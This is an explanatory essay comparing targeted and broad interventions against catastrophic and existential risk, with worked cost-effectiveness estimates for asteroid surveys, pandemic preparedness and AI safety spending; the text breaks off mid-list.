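# Targeted and broad ways of reducing catastrophic risk, and whether targeted work is underfunded

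## What counts as targeted and what counts as broad

Targeted and broad interventions are two ways of trying to protect humanity's long-term future. A targeted intervention aims at a specific effect on the far future, usually by reducing a named risk. A standard example is searching the sky for asteroids on course to hit the Earth. A broad intervention improves general capacities, such as education, scientific skill or good government, and relies on many benefits that nobody can foresee individually. Beckstead (2013) drew this distinction in his philosophy doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, and left open which kind does more good. Whether targeted work is underfunded (that is, whether moving the next dollar into it from broad work would do more good) depends partly on which activities count as targeted and which as broad.

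Much of the writing on the subject concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea, and Beckstead lists nuclear war, catastrophic climate change and future forms of bioterrorism as possible causes. Catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers any global disaster, whether or not humanity could recover. Maheshwari, in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, recalls a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a nuclear war kills 99 percent of the world's population. Such a war would be a catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors died out or never rebuilt.

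Parfit thought that the worst part of extinction would be the loss of everyone who could have lived afterwards, rather than the deaths of the people alive at the time. Beckstead builds on this by arguing that humanity may last for millions of years or far longer, which makes the expected value of the future enormous. He thinks some present actions would improve that future by a fraction that is not absurdly small, such as one millionth. So, for the world as a whole, what matters most is how present actions affect the very long run. On this reasoning, a 1 percent existential risk reduces the expected value of the entire future by 1 percent. The argument relies on contested assumptions, including that further generations with good lives make history better and that the value of a gamble equals its expected value. Philosophers who hold that a person loses nothing by never coming into existence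 deny the first of these, and Beckstead says he is not very confident in his conclusion. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney add that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view. On the expansive form, there are many ways to improve the far future, and these determine the value of the options in nearly every choice. Broad work seems to fit the expansive form better, since it is hard to see how ordinary schooling could matter in a million years unless many other ordinary things did too.

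### Ripple effects and the spectrum

Broad work depends on ripple effects, the indirect consequences of an action for other people and later generations. Beckstead gives the example of curing a child's blindness. People usually count only the benefit to the child, who has a better life. But the parents also have more free time, the school spends less on teaching the child, and the child grows up to be a more productive worker. Each of these changes affects more people, who affect others in turn, and if the ripples last long enough, they could far exceed the original benefit. Economists make a similar assumption when they discount future benefits because resources available earlier would have compounded through growth. Some good deeds surely have stronger ripple effects than others, and Beckstead suggests that better computers have stronger ones than hospice care.

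He therefore defines broad approaches as those that rely on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects, and targeted approaches as those that aim at more specific effects on the far future, or at a relatively narrow class of ripple effects. Better education for talented youth is near the broad end of the spectrum, and stopping an asteroid is near the targeted end. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future is somewhere between them, because its results are diffuse but the teacher has a particular kind of result in view. A targeted intervention may therefore still work indirectly. An intervention's place on the spectrum depends on how specific its intended effect is, and so on how much a funder could explain beforehand about why the money should help.

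Beckstead (2013) put the contrast a little differently in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, a July 2013 talk that offered only preliminary thoughts. The talk contrasted work on specific pivotal challenges with work on humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of possible challenges. The two versions mostly agree, but they can classify the same work differently. A grain reserve, for example, adds to humanity's capacity to cope with several sorts of disaster, but the way it helps hungry people is foreseeable.

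Beckstead also sorts an action's benefits into three kinds, and this sorting is easy to confuse with the spectrum. Proximate benefits are the fairly predictable, fairly short-run ones, such as the child's sight. Other benefits come from speeding up development, so that the world moves along its existing path sooner. A trajectory change alters the path itself. He suggests picturing the world's trajectory as a collection of graphs that show things such as wealth, technology or happiness over time. Speeding up development shifts the curves to the left, while a trajectory change gives them a different shape. Thomas Edison's light bulb mostly sped up development, since somebody else would have invented one later. The US Constitution changed the trajectory, because its framers could easily have written a different document and theirs is now hard to amend. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*,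 Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, describes one way in which such changes can last. If a society has several long-term equilibria, an early action may determine which of them it ends up in.

Beckstead treats preventing an existential catastrophe as the extreme case of a trajectory change. Usage has since varied, and *Past and future trajectory changes* reserves the term for lasting improvements made other than by preventing such a catastrophe. The wider sense puts extinction and slightly worse political institutions on one scale, but Beckstead expects the two to call for different methods. We can reasonably ask which existential risks are largest and what would reduce each one. Guessing which small change in norms or institutions will persist for thousands of years is much less promising, because there are so many possibilities and few have a significance that anyone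 could predict. For those smaller changes, he looks to indirect means, such as better science, better moral upbringing and better political systems.

This mattered to him because it affects ordinary priorities. People mostly judge good works by their immediate benefits. Someone who accepts the argument about the far future but still judges this way is in effect betting that the ripple effects of everyday good works will do more for the far future than the best targeted attempts. That bet may be right if the best options are broad. The more targeted the best options are, the more ordinary priorities have to change.

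Even a preference for broad work could lead to surprising priorities, since some good causes may have much further-reaching ripple effects than others. Beckstead came to think that reducing suffering on factory farms matters less, relative to other things, than he had believed, because he expects it to do little to shape the far future. He also found it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is, other things being equal, more important than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. The support for these uncomfortable conclusions is thin, and he writes in the same passage that no one knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions reach or how positive they are.

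### Causal steps and causal paths

The vocabulary spread through effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. "Narrow" became a common synonym for "targeted" there, and "broad" came to mean several things. Wiblin (2015), in *What is a "broad intervention" and what is a "narrow intervention"?*, tried to separate the meanings with causal diagrams, which trace an action through its intermediate effects to the final goal. He reported that people typically classed studying mathematics and improving humanity's forecasting through prediction markets as broader, and specialising in one technical question about nanotechnology or trying to stop a war between India and Pakistan as narrower.

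An action can be few or many steps from its goal, and it can reach that goal by few or many separate paths, with all four combinations occurring. In a reply to Wiblin, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt used "direct" and "indirect" for the number of steps and "narrow" and "broad" for the number of paths.

| | Few paths (narrow) | Many paths (broad) |
|---|---|---|
| **Few steps (direct)** | Deflecting an asteroid that is on course to hit the Earth | Holding grain reserves that could feed people after a war, a volcanic eruption or a crop disease |
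| **Many steps (indirect)** | Answering one technical question about nanotechnology, in the hope that designers and regulators later act on the answer | Promoting peace, or educating talented youth |

A plan is less likely to work the more steps it needs, but having several independent paths to the goal improves the odds. If a plan needs ten steps in a row, each with an independent 90 percent chance of success, it works about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If there are five independent plans like this and any one of them would be enough, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent. Cotton-Barratt is particularly suspicious of interventions that are both indirect and narrow because a mistake about any single step can make the whole plan fail.

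The protection disappears if the paths all depend on the same step. Wiblin gives the example of lobbying to change education policy. A new law might have many good effects, but none of them will happen unless it passes. If it has a one-in-five chance of passing, the plan has at most a one-in-five chance of working, no matter how many paths follow from the law.

There is also no exact way to count steps. Wiblin proposes, as a rule of thumb, counting a step only if it is less than 99 percent likely to happen, though he concedes that the answer still depends on what one lumps together. The rule would leave out every step in a chain of 50 independent steps that are each 99 percent likely, even though the chain would fail about two times in five.

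The choice of end point can matter more than the number of paths or steps. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives bed nets as its example of a narrow intervention. They save lives in just one way and in a few steps. Somebody distributes the net, somebody installs it, and it keeps mosquitoes off the sleeper. Wiblin's list puts the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for such nets, among the broader options. Both classifications make sense because they use different end points. The wiki entry stops at lives saved, while Wiblin's list gives "general human empowerment" as the goal, and saving a child from malaria can contribute to that in a great many ways.

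### Risk factors

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) draws a different distinction. As *Existential risk factor* summarises his usage, an existential risk factor is anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor is anything that decreases it. His leading example of a risk factor is great-power war, meaning war between the world's most powerful states. Such a war could make the destruction of humanity's potential more likely without itself destroying that potential.

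Ord explained how to measure a factor in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with an organisation that advises people on careers. Imagine a button that would remove the factor for the coming century and change nothing else. The size of the factor is the resulting fall in total existential risk:

size of factor = P(catastrophe) − P(catastrophe, given that the factor is absent)

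He guesses that eliminating great-power war would cut the total risk by roughly a tenth. He puts that total at about one in six for the century, so great-power war contributes about one in sixty. The same calculation works for a named risk such as asteroids, so the two can be compared directly, and asteroids contribute far less than 1 percent.

The sizes of different factors do not add up to the total, because factors overlap. Suppose that some catastrophe can happen only if a great-power war breaks out while one of the parties holds a dangerous engineered pathogen. Removing either the war or the pathogen would remove all of that risk, so adding the sizes of the two factors would count the same reduction twice.

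Great-power war is broad in the sense that it affects many risks in many ways, but it is also a specific kind of event involving a small number of states. Ord told 80,000 Hours that effective altruists who worry about existential risk have tended to miss this. They see someone who works on asteroids as a colleague, but may not see someone who tries to ease tension between China and America the same way, although by Ord's estimates great-power war contributes much more risk than asteroids do.

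He also called the idea of risk factors dangerous. Better education is probably a security factor, as are many other things that everyone already considers important, so people who cared about existential risk might do generic work on these and neglect particular dangers where their efforts would count for more. Some factors have only a small effect on risk, and the large ones are influenced by almost everything, so one person can barely change them. The measure describes how much the risk would change if someone could alter a factor at will, which no donor can do.

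### Three hard cases

Strengthening health systems can include both broad and targeted work. A clinic treats many illnesses, and healthy people learn and produce more, with further effects that nobody can trace. A laboratory network that detects unknown pathogens is aimed at a single named danger, though it may well be in the same ministry's budget. One of Ord's interviewers at 80,000 Hours suggested that serious warming could weaken health systems and leave the world more open to pandemics. Ord thought this plausible but doubted that it would add much risk. He estimates the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic at about one in 10,000 per century. If, in line with an illustration he gave, extreme climate change has a one-in-twenty chance of happening and would multiply that risk by ten, the extra risk is 0.05 × 9 × 0.0001, or about one in 22,000. That is small beside the one in 1,000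 that he assigns to existential catastrophe from climate change. So the existential case for funding health systems probably rests on a fairly targeted purpose, protection against engineered pandemics, which he counts among the biggest risks. The results could be very different for catastrophes that humanity would survive, since a pandemic that kills many millions is far more likely than one that kills everybody.

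Preventing great-power war has been called both broad and targeted. The wiki uses promoting peace as its model of a broad intervention, while Wiblin's list of narrow ones included stopping one particular war. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a long profile of the problem, supports either label. International tension makes other dangers worse even without a war. For example, the Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons for years after it signed the 1972 convention against them, and rivalry could now lead states to neglect safety as they compete over advanced AI. War could also cause an existential catastrophe directly, and the profile puts the chance of that in the next century between 0.05 and 2 percent. (Ord's figure of one in sixty isn't directly comparable, because it includes the indirect effects.) Although the goal is broad, many of the projects the profile suggests are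 targeted, such as developing expertise in the riskiest bilateral relationships, building systems for managing crises quickly, researching sanctions and deterrence, and tightening control of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

Better forecasting may be the hardest of these cases to classify. It would help with decisions about almost anything, which is presumably why people class it as broad, and it fits the description of general capacity in Beckstead's July talk. By the definition in his thesis, it could belong nearer the middle, because it affects the future only through the quality of decisions, and a forecast achieves nothing until somebody with power acts on it. Better forecasting could also do harm, for example if an aggressor used good forecasts to time an attack. Wiblin points out that a plan may have many paths to better prediction, but all of them are worthless if better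 prediction turns out to be harmful. A forecasting tournament on one question, such as the chance that a certain type of laboratory will leak a dangerous pathogen, would be targeted on any of the definitions.

### How a label can prejudge the comparison

Wiblin observes that people who describe their work as broad or robust usually ignore how uncertain it is whether the later steps in the chain of effects are good, neutral or bad. This biases comparisons with targeted work. A scholarship fund will look like a safer bet than an asteroid survey if one traces the fund's effects only as far as better-educated graduates but the survey's effects all the way to the survival of civilization. A meaningful comparison has to trace both to the same endpoint.

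The standard of proof can also bias the comparison. Cotton-Barratt thinks direct and narrow interventions should normally meet a higher standard, because evidence about them is easier to get. That seems right as advice on how much to investigate before funding something. But if a funder also uses the higher standard to rank options, a targeted project with middling evidence can lose to a broad one with none, because nobody expected the broad one to produce any.

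Spending totals also depend on how activities are sorted. Much of a national health budget helps a little against pandemics, and whether that money counts as spending on pandemic risk largely determines whether the risk looks neglected. Some writers argue that history favours broad work and others reply that broad work already receives vastly more money, but the two groups may have different activities in mind. It is also unfair to compare the best targeted project anyone can find with the average of all government spending on schools. A donor choosing between a crisis line and a scholarship fund needs an estimate of what each would achieve, and can start on both estimates without first deciding which is broad.

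## Estimating what a targeted intervention achieves

A project aimed at a single danger has one main effect to estimate, which keeps the arithmetic short. It needs four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the catastrophe happens within some period, usually a century, if nobody carries out the project
- *f*, the fraction of that probability that the project removes
- *V*, what the catastrophe would destroy, counted in lives or years of life
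- *C*, the cost of the project

The expected benefit is then

lives saved per dollar = (p × f × V) / C

and turning the fraction upside down gives the cost of saving one life. Note that *f* is a fraction of the risk. If a danger has a 10 percent chance of happening and a project removes 1 percent of it, the risk falls to 9.9 percent. Someone who mistook the 1 percent for a percentage point would have the risk fall to 9 percent, and would overstate the benefit tenfold.

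Since the formula multiplies its inputs, a tenfold error in any of them makes a tenfold error in the answer, so most of the uncertainty comes from the inputs that people know least about. Published costs for the same project may differ by a factor of ten. Estimates of the chance that a pandemic kills everyone this century differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and estimates of the number of future lives differ by a factor of ten billion.

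### The Spaceguard Survey

Asteroids are one of the smallest risks to humanity's survival, and they are the best measured. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use them to argue that the best ways of helping the far future do more good than the best ways of helping people now. Their benchmark for helping people now is mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

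In the 1990s NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids that might hit the Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million, and astronomers had tracked all asteroids at least 10 kilometres across in over 99 percent of the sky. Most of the inputs for the following estimate of its value come from Newberry (2021), *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*

1. The record of past impacts implies that an asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once in 1.5 million centuries, so the chance in any one century is 1 in 1.5 million.
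2. Humanity would probably survive even this. Newberry assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction if such an asteroid hits, which makes *p* 1 in 150 million.
3. Early warning would let people try to deflect the asteroid, or build bunkers and store food. Newberry assumes that this would avert 5 percent of the risk. The survey therefore reduced the risk of extinction by 1 in 3 billion.
4. Dividing by the cost gives a reduction of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100.
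5. If 100 trillion (10¹⁴) people are still to come, that is 0.05 lives per $100, or about $2,100 per life.

On these numbers the survey was about twice as good as mosquito nets.

The survey found no asteroid on a collision course, so astronomers could lower the estimated chance of a large impact in the next hundred years from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million. The survey's value was the chance, judged beforehand, that it would find such an asteroid in time for people to act. The hundredfold fall in the estimate doesn't measure that benefit, because the survey didn't change any asteroid's path.

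The astronomy is good, but the result also depends on a less certain cost estimate. Newberry puts the total cost to date at about $600 million and warns that the figure of around $70 million may omit some costs. Using the higher figure and leaving the other inputs unchanged, saving a life costs $18,000, far more than it does with mosquito nets. Some of the extra money presumably paid for finding smaller asteroids, so the right figure may lie in between.

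Newberry estimates a 1 in 5,000 chance per century that a smaller asteroid, between 1 and 10 kilometres across, hits Earth, and NASA thought such an impact could kill a quarter of the world's population. Assuming the same 5 percent chance of averting the damage, the survey saved about 19,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. That comes to $31,600 per life at the higher cost and about $3,700 at the lower.

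### Pandemics and AI

The estimates for larger dangers rely on weaker evidence. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, consider a programme to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. Using World Bank figures, they calculate that this would cost about $250 billion over a century. The World Bank expected such systems to prevent at least 20 percent of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cut this to 1 percent for pandemics that could end humanity, because anyone who made such a pathogen would probably design it to get past medical defences.

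"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" estimates the probability of human extinction from biological threats in three ways. One uses an informal survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2 percent from an engineered pandemic and 0.05 percent from a natural one.

Another estimate starts from laboratory accidents. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that accidents in American research on potentially pandemic pathogens have a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance per year of starting a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiply the result by four to cover research in other countries, and assume 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would end in extinction.

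They also extrapolate from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks. Among chemical and biological attacks, those that kill ten times as many people are roughly a third as common. If there is one attack a year, this pattern holds up to 5 billion deaths, and a tenth of attacks that large cause extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is about 1.4 in a million.

They then value the future at 10¹⁶ years of life. Saving one year costs between 13 cents, using the survey's highest risk estimate, and $1,600, using the lowest risk estimate for laboratory accidents. The same programme would cost at least $250,000 per year of life if it only prevented outbreaks of the sizes seen in past biological attacks.

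Greaves and MacAskill leave out the conference survey, which gives the highest risk estimates, and average the other two methods to get a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction this century. They have no comparable data for AI. Experts surveyed put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at between 1 and 10 percent, and Greaves and MacAskill use 0.1 percent to be cautious. They then estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on safety research and policy would prevent such a catastrophe in at least 1 percent of the cases where it would otherwise occur. The results for all three dangers follow.

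| Project | Cost | Risk this century | Fraction removed | Lives per $100 if 10¹⁴ are at stake | If 10¹⁸ | If 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey | $71 million | 1 in 150 million | 5% | 0.05 | 500 | 500 million |
| Health systems, against pandemics | $250 billion | 1 in 22,000 | 1% | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

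The table is a poor guide to how AI work compares with well-targeted pandemic work. It makes AI work appear about 5,000 times as cost-effective as pandemic work. A factor of 22 comes from the higher risk, and the remaining factor of 250 comes from assuming that $1 billion removes as large a fraction of the risk from AI as $250 billion removes of the risk from pandemics. The $250 billion pays for a very broad health programme that nobody chose with extinction in mind. Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect that there are much cheaper ways to reduce the extreme risks. They point out that the unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while its counterpart for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million.

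### Measured inputs and assumed ones

In the table, only the cost of the survey and the frequency of impacts come from measurement. The cost of the health systems is a projection, and both inputs for AI are judgments. The pandemic risk draws on real counts of wars, attacks and accidents, but the step from those counts to extinction is a guess, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their figure of 1 in 10,000 somewhat arbitrary.

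Every value of *f* is also a judgment, even for asteroids. Newberry describes his 5 percent as a placeholder. The research group AI Impacts suggests 50 percent for a detection and deflection programme, following a 2007 paper by Jason Matheny. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) also relies on Matheny, who estimated that a $20 billion deflection system could halve a one-in-a-million risk. That gives $400 per life with 10¹⁴ lives at stake, but it assumes that every such impact would end humanity. With the 1 percent chance of extinction that Newberry uses, the cost would be $40,000 per life.

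Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that numbers such as the assumed 1 percent reduction are arbitrary, but they reply that a conclusion can hold even if the guesses behind it are very wrong. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, AI work saves 4,000 times as many lives per dollar in expectation as mosquito nets, so the risk and the fraction removed could each be about 60 times smaller before the two were equal. In their example of AI work doing worse than nets, the risk is only 0.001 percent and $1 billion removes only 0.001 percent of that, which gives 0.001 lives per $100. They consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable, though they acknowledge that this is contentious.

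This reply works when comparing a project with a far weaker alternative. It is much less useful for choosing between two projects that aim at different dangers. If an analyst assumes that $1 billion removes 1 percent of either danger, the ranking depends only on which danger the analyst thinks is bigger. To judge which project works better, a funder would need evidence about what each one does. For health systems, for example, the funder might ask how quickly laboratories identify an unfamiliar pathogen and how much that slows its spread.

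Getting such evidence costs money, but the evidence may be worth more than the project. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) gives a method for calculating the value of learning the true size of a global risk or the true effectiveness of a countermeasure, using objects that might hit the Earth as an example. Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly recommend paying for better risk assessments before spending large sums on the basis of unreliable ones.

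### How many future lives there are

The smallest figure Greaves and MacAskill use is 10¹⁴ lives. It assumes 10 billion people per century for a million years, about as long as a typical mammalian species lasts. Their main estimate of 10²⁴ allows for space settlement and conscious computer programs. They do not think either is certain, but even a small chance of a vast future can account for most of the expected number of future people. A 50 percent chance that nobody lives after us would only halve that number. A 1 percent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years would raise it from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶.

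Some of the comparisons depend on the number of lives assumed to be at stake. The pandemic programme saves slightly fewer lives per dollar than mosquito nets if that number is 10¹⁴, but thousands of times more if it is 10¹⁸.

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that all these figures are too high, partly because of background risk, the risk from every other danger. A project that prevents a pandemic saves a long future only if nothing else destroys humanity soon afterwards. Many people who worry about existential risk put the total risk at around 20 percent this century. If it stayed that high in every later century, humanity could expect to last only about four more centuries, and the expected number of future lives would fall from 10¹⁴ to 40 billion. It is also misleading to estimate *p* and *V* separately, because a world with more risk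 has fewer future people to save.

The first two columns of the next table show how this changes the pandemic programme's cost per year of life saved. Thorstad miscopies the lower bound of the conference survey, so the table uses Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own figure. The last column gives Millett and Snyder-Beattie's results for people who care mostly about the near future.

| Method for estimating the risk | All future generations count | The same, with a 20% total risk per century | Benefits and costs discounted by 5% a year |
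|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Past wars and attacks | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Thorstad compares these costs with the roughly $100 that the best global health charities spend to save a year of life. If the risk is 20 percent per century, most of the pandemic estimates are far above $100, and they rise further if the protection lasts only one century. If the total risk is 1 percent per century, the estimates are very close to the original ones.

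His other reason is that there may be few future people. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries, and one projection he cites has only 20 to 30 billion people still to be born. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue that it is not, in standard population models. According to Thorstad, they find that wars and famines in the coming decades might change the number of future people by a hundredth to a tenth as much as extinction would. If so, preventing disasters that humanity would survive deserves a much larger share of the budget.

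Both objections apply to the most likely futures, but the people they criticise are relying on less likely ones. Greaves and colleagues also reach 10¹⁴ by assuming a 0.1 percent chance that humanity survives for a billion years. If the risk of extinction were constant, it would have to be below one in a million per century to allow even that chance. So anyone who accepts the figure must think it at least slightly possible that humanity will become extraordinarily safe, for instance because this century is unusually dangerous and later ones are not. That doesn't seem unreasonable, but the astronomical results depend on it, and measurements of asteroids or pathogens provide no evidence about it.

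### Counting only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should do much more about catastrophic risk even if future generations do not matter, because these disasters could kill billions of people who are already alive. They combine Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war, into a chance of about 17 percent that at least one of these happens. If the risk is spread evenly over time, an American alive today has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one of these disasters within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

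Replacing 10¹⁴ lives in the formula with 8 billion gives a rough estimate of the benefit to people alive now. With Greaves and MacAskill's cautious inputs for AI, and assuming that the catastrophe kills everyone, $1 billion saves 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, about three times the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets. With Ord's risk of 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the cost falls to $125 per life. For someone who cares only about people alive now, which option is cheaper therefore depends on the size of the risk.

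The pandemic programme does worse on this basis. Under the discounted results, only the estimate based on the conference survey puts the cost below $100,000 per year of life, which rich countries often treat as the limit for health spending. But these results count only pandemics that cause extinction. Better health systems would also prevent ordinary ones, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation has no category between disasters that kill up to 100,000 people and the end of humanity. Gryphon Scientific thought that an escaped influenza virus could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. If such escapes are as likely as the laboratory method implies and the programme prevents a fifth of them, it saves a life for between $20,000 and $20 million. This range is very wide, but most of the programme's value to people alive now probably comes from preventing pandemics that humanity would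 survive.

Greaves and MacAskill point out that even someone who thinks nothing is lost if future people never exist can have a strong reason to care about AI. AI might leave a huge population alive but under the permanent control of a dictator or a machine with bad goals, and preventing that would benefit people who will exist either way.

### Backfiring

So far *f* has been positive, but some projects increase the risk they aim to reduce. A project with a 60 percent chance of removing 1 percent of a risk and a 40 percent chance of adding 1 percent removes only 0.2 percent on average. If the harm in the bad case were twice as large, the project would do more harm than good on average. This is true however large the future is, because its size multiplies the harm and the benefit by the same number.

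Biology has the clearest examples. Scientists have altered influenza viruses to make them spread more easily, and one group modified mousepox so that it killed every infected mouse and overcame the vaccine. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that this work had scientific merit and no malicious purpose, but their laboratory method counts accidents in such research, and misuse of its results, as a source of extinction risk. A funder who pays for such research to prepare for pandemics should subtract the danger it creates from its expected benefit. Conn (2017), in *The Future of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks*, describes a companion paper from the institute, an Oxford research centre, on how funding agencies can deal with high-risk research.

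Asteroids raise a milder version of the problem. Newberry says little about deflection, partly because he worries about information hazards, meaning harm from spreading true information. Presumably he is concerned that a method for pushing an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. This caution is one reason why the 5 percent remains a placeholder.

On the general worry about backfiring, Greaves and MacAskill say it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to make AI more dangerous as to make it safer. That seems right for the field as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular project is safe. The risk of backfiring varies a great deal within a field. For example, adding staff to the Biological Weapons Convention spreads little dangerous knowledge, while making a new pathogen in order to study it may spread a lot.

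### Past averages and the next dollar

A successful programme makes the next project in the same field look better than it is. Newberry puts the cost of finding any remaining asteroids over 10 kilometres at no more than $1.2 billion. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, this would save 0.00003 lives per $100 with 10¹⁴ lives at stake, compared with 0.05 for the original survey. The marginal value, meaning the good done by the next unit of money, is about 1,700 times lower than the average so far, because the remaining risk of an impact is a hundred times smaller and the search costs 17 times as much. A request for new money probably overstates what the money would achieve if it takes both its cost and its benefit from a finished programme.

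Newberry's own figure for the remaining asteroids, just under $1,800 per life, is wrong for a different reason. It leaves out two factors he used earlier, the 1 percent chance of extinction and the 5 percent chance of averting it. With both restored, the cost is about $3.6 million per life. His figure would make the second search ten times better value than the first, even though the second costs twice as much as he estimates for the first and addresses a hundredth of the risk. When an estimate makes finishing a nearly solved problem look like better value than starting it, someone should check for a missing factor.

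Analysts can also get an estimate wrong by ignoring what would have happened anyway. If another agency would have carried out the same asteroid survey ten years later, the first survey added only ten years of protection. Its benefit falls to roughly a tenth, which raises the cost from $2,100 to $21,000 per life. Analysts make this mistake when they compare the world after a project with the world before it, instead of with the world without the project. This is a real danger for private donors to asteroid work, because NASA's budget for planetary defence grew by more than 4,000 percent in ten years, according to the article from which Newberry takes his costs. A donor who pays for a telescope that NASA would have bought the following year has mostly saved NASA money, and the value of the gift depends on what NASA does with that money.

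## Estimating what a broad intervention achieves

Better schools might reduce existential risk in several ways at once, so estimating their effect takes several calculations where an asteroid survey needs one. For each path, an analyst has to work out how much the schooling changes some intermediate factor, such as the number of scientists, and how much that factor changes the risk. Adding the paths together gives

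fall in risk = sum over all paths of (change in the factor × fall in risk per unit of the factor)

which takes the place of *p* × *f* in the earlier formula. Any path that raises the risk enters with a minus sign. The second number in the brackets is usually much harder to find than the first. Schools keep records of their pupils, but nobody can observe how the risk of extinction responds to a thousand extra graduates.

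### From the classroom to lower risk

Greaves and Tarsney describe two of the paths by which better education might reduce catastrophic risk. It would produce better-informed voters, who might demand better policies on climate change, nuclear proliferation and pandemics. It would also improve the supply of scientists, engineers and officials, some of whom will work on managing these risks. Greaves and Tarsney think the direction of these effects is clearer than their size, and they cite no data on either path. A third path goes through economic growth, where even the direction of the effect is disputed.

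The path through voters has at least four steps. Extra schooling has to make people better informed about the dangers, they have to vote differently as a result, governments have to respond, and the new policies have to work. Researchers can test the first step, and part of the second, fairly well. For instance, when a country raises its school-leaving age, children born just after the cut-off date stay in school longer than those born just before it. Comparing the two groups as adults shows how the extra schooling affected their knowledge and voting. But this comparison can't test the later steps, because both groups live under the same government and face the same risk of nuclear war. Comparing whole countries could show effects on policy, but countries with better schools are usually richer as well, and it is hard to separate the effects of schooling from those of wealth.

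A selective programme for talented teenagers would be a good test of how much an intervention can increase the supply of scientists. Students who get in would probably have done well anyway, so the useful comparison is between the later papers and patents of applicants who narrowly got in and those of applicants who narrowly missed. Suppose a programme spends $10,000 on each of 10,000 students, and researchers find from this comparison that it turned 500 of them into scientists who would otherwise have done something else. If one scientist in a thousand works on reducing an existential risk, the programme has added half a person to that work for $100 million. A donor who wanted only that could hire somebody directly for far less. These numbers are invented, but with any realistic ones, the case for the programme would depend mostly on whether the other scientists' work makes the world safer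 or more dangerous.

### Whether more science makes the world safer

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, tries to answer that question for biology. His model counts what science has historically added to incomes and health, and subtracts the harm from new biological weapons that faster science would bring forward. In his preferred version, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

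To estimate the dangers, Clancy uses a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. Half were specialists and half superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions. They debated 59 questions in groups and revised their answers. The median specialist's final estimate was a 10.25 percent chance that by 2100 an engineered pathogen will have killed more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster's was 4 percent.

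In the model, deaths on that scale do not outweigh the benefits of science. To outweigh them, the new dangers would have to kill an extra 0.15 percent of people every year, about 12 million at today's population, and both groups expected far fewer deaths than that. The result depends on the chance that civilization ends altogether. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. With the specialists' forecasts, one version of the model implies that faster science does more harm than good if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. By proportion, the superforecasters' lower risk would raise that threshold to at least 14,000 years.

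Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, and with their numbers only someone who puts a very high value on the long-run future would want to avoid speeding science up. But people who worry about existential risk generally do. The lowest figure in the previous section was based on a million years of human life, which may be enough to justify avoiding faster science on either set of forecasts. People who accept such figures could therefore have a reason not to pay for more biologists in general. Scholarships for people who want to work on vaccines or disease detection look safer, but that condition puts them much closer to the targeted end of the spectrum.

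### One year of faster development

Beckstead offers a deliberately rough calculation about development as a whole. He supposes that over the next 100 years:

1. there is a 1 percent chance of a war between major nuclear powers
2. there is a 1 percent chance that such a war leads to a major nuclear war
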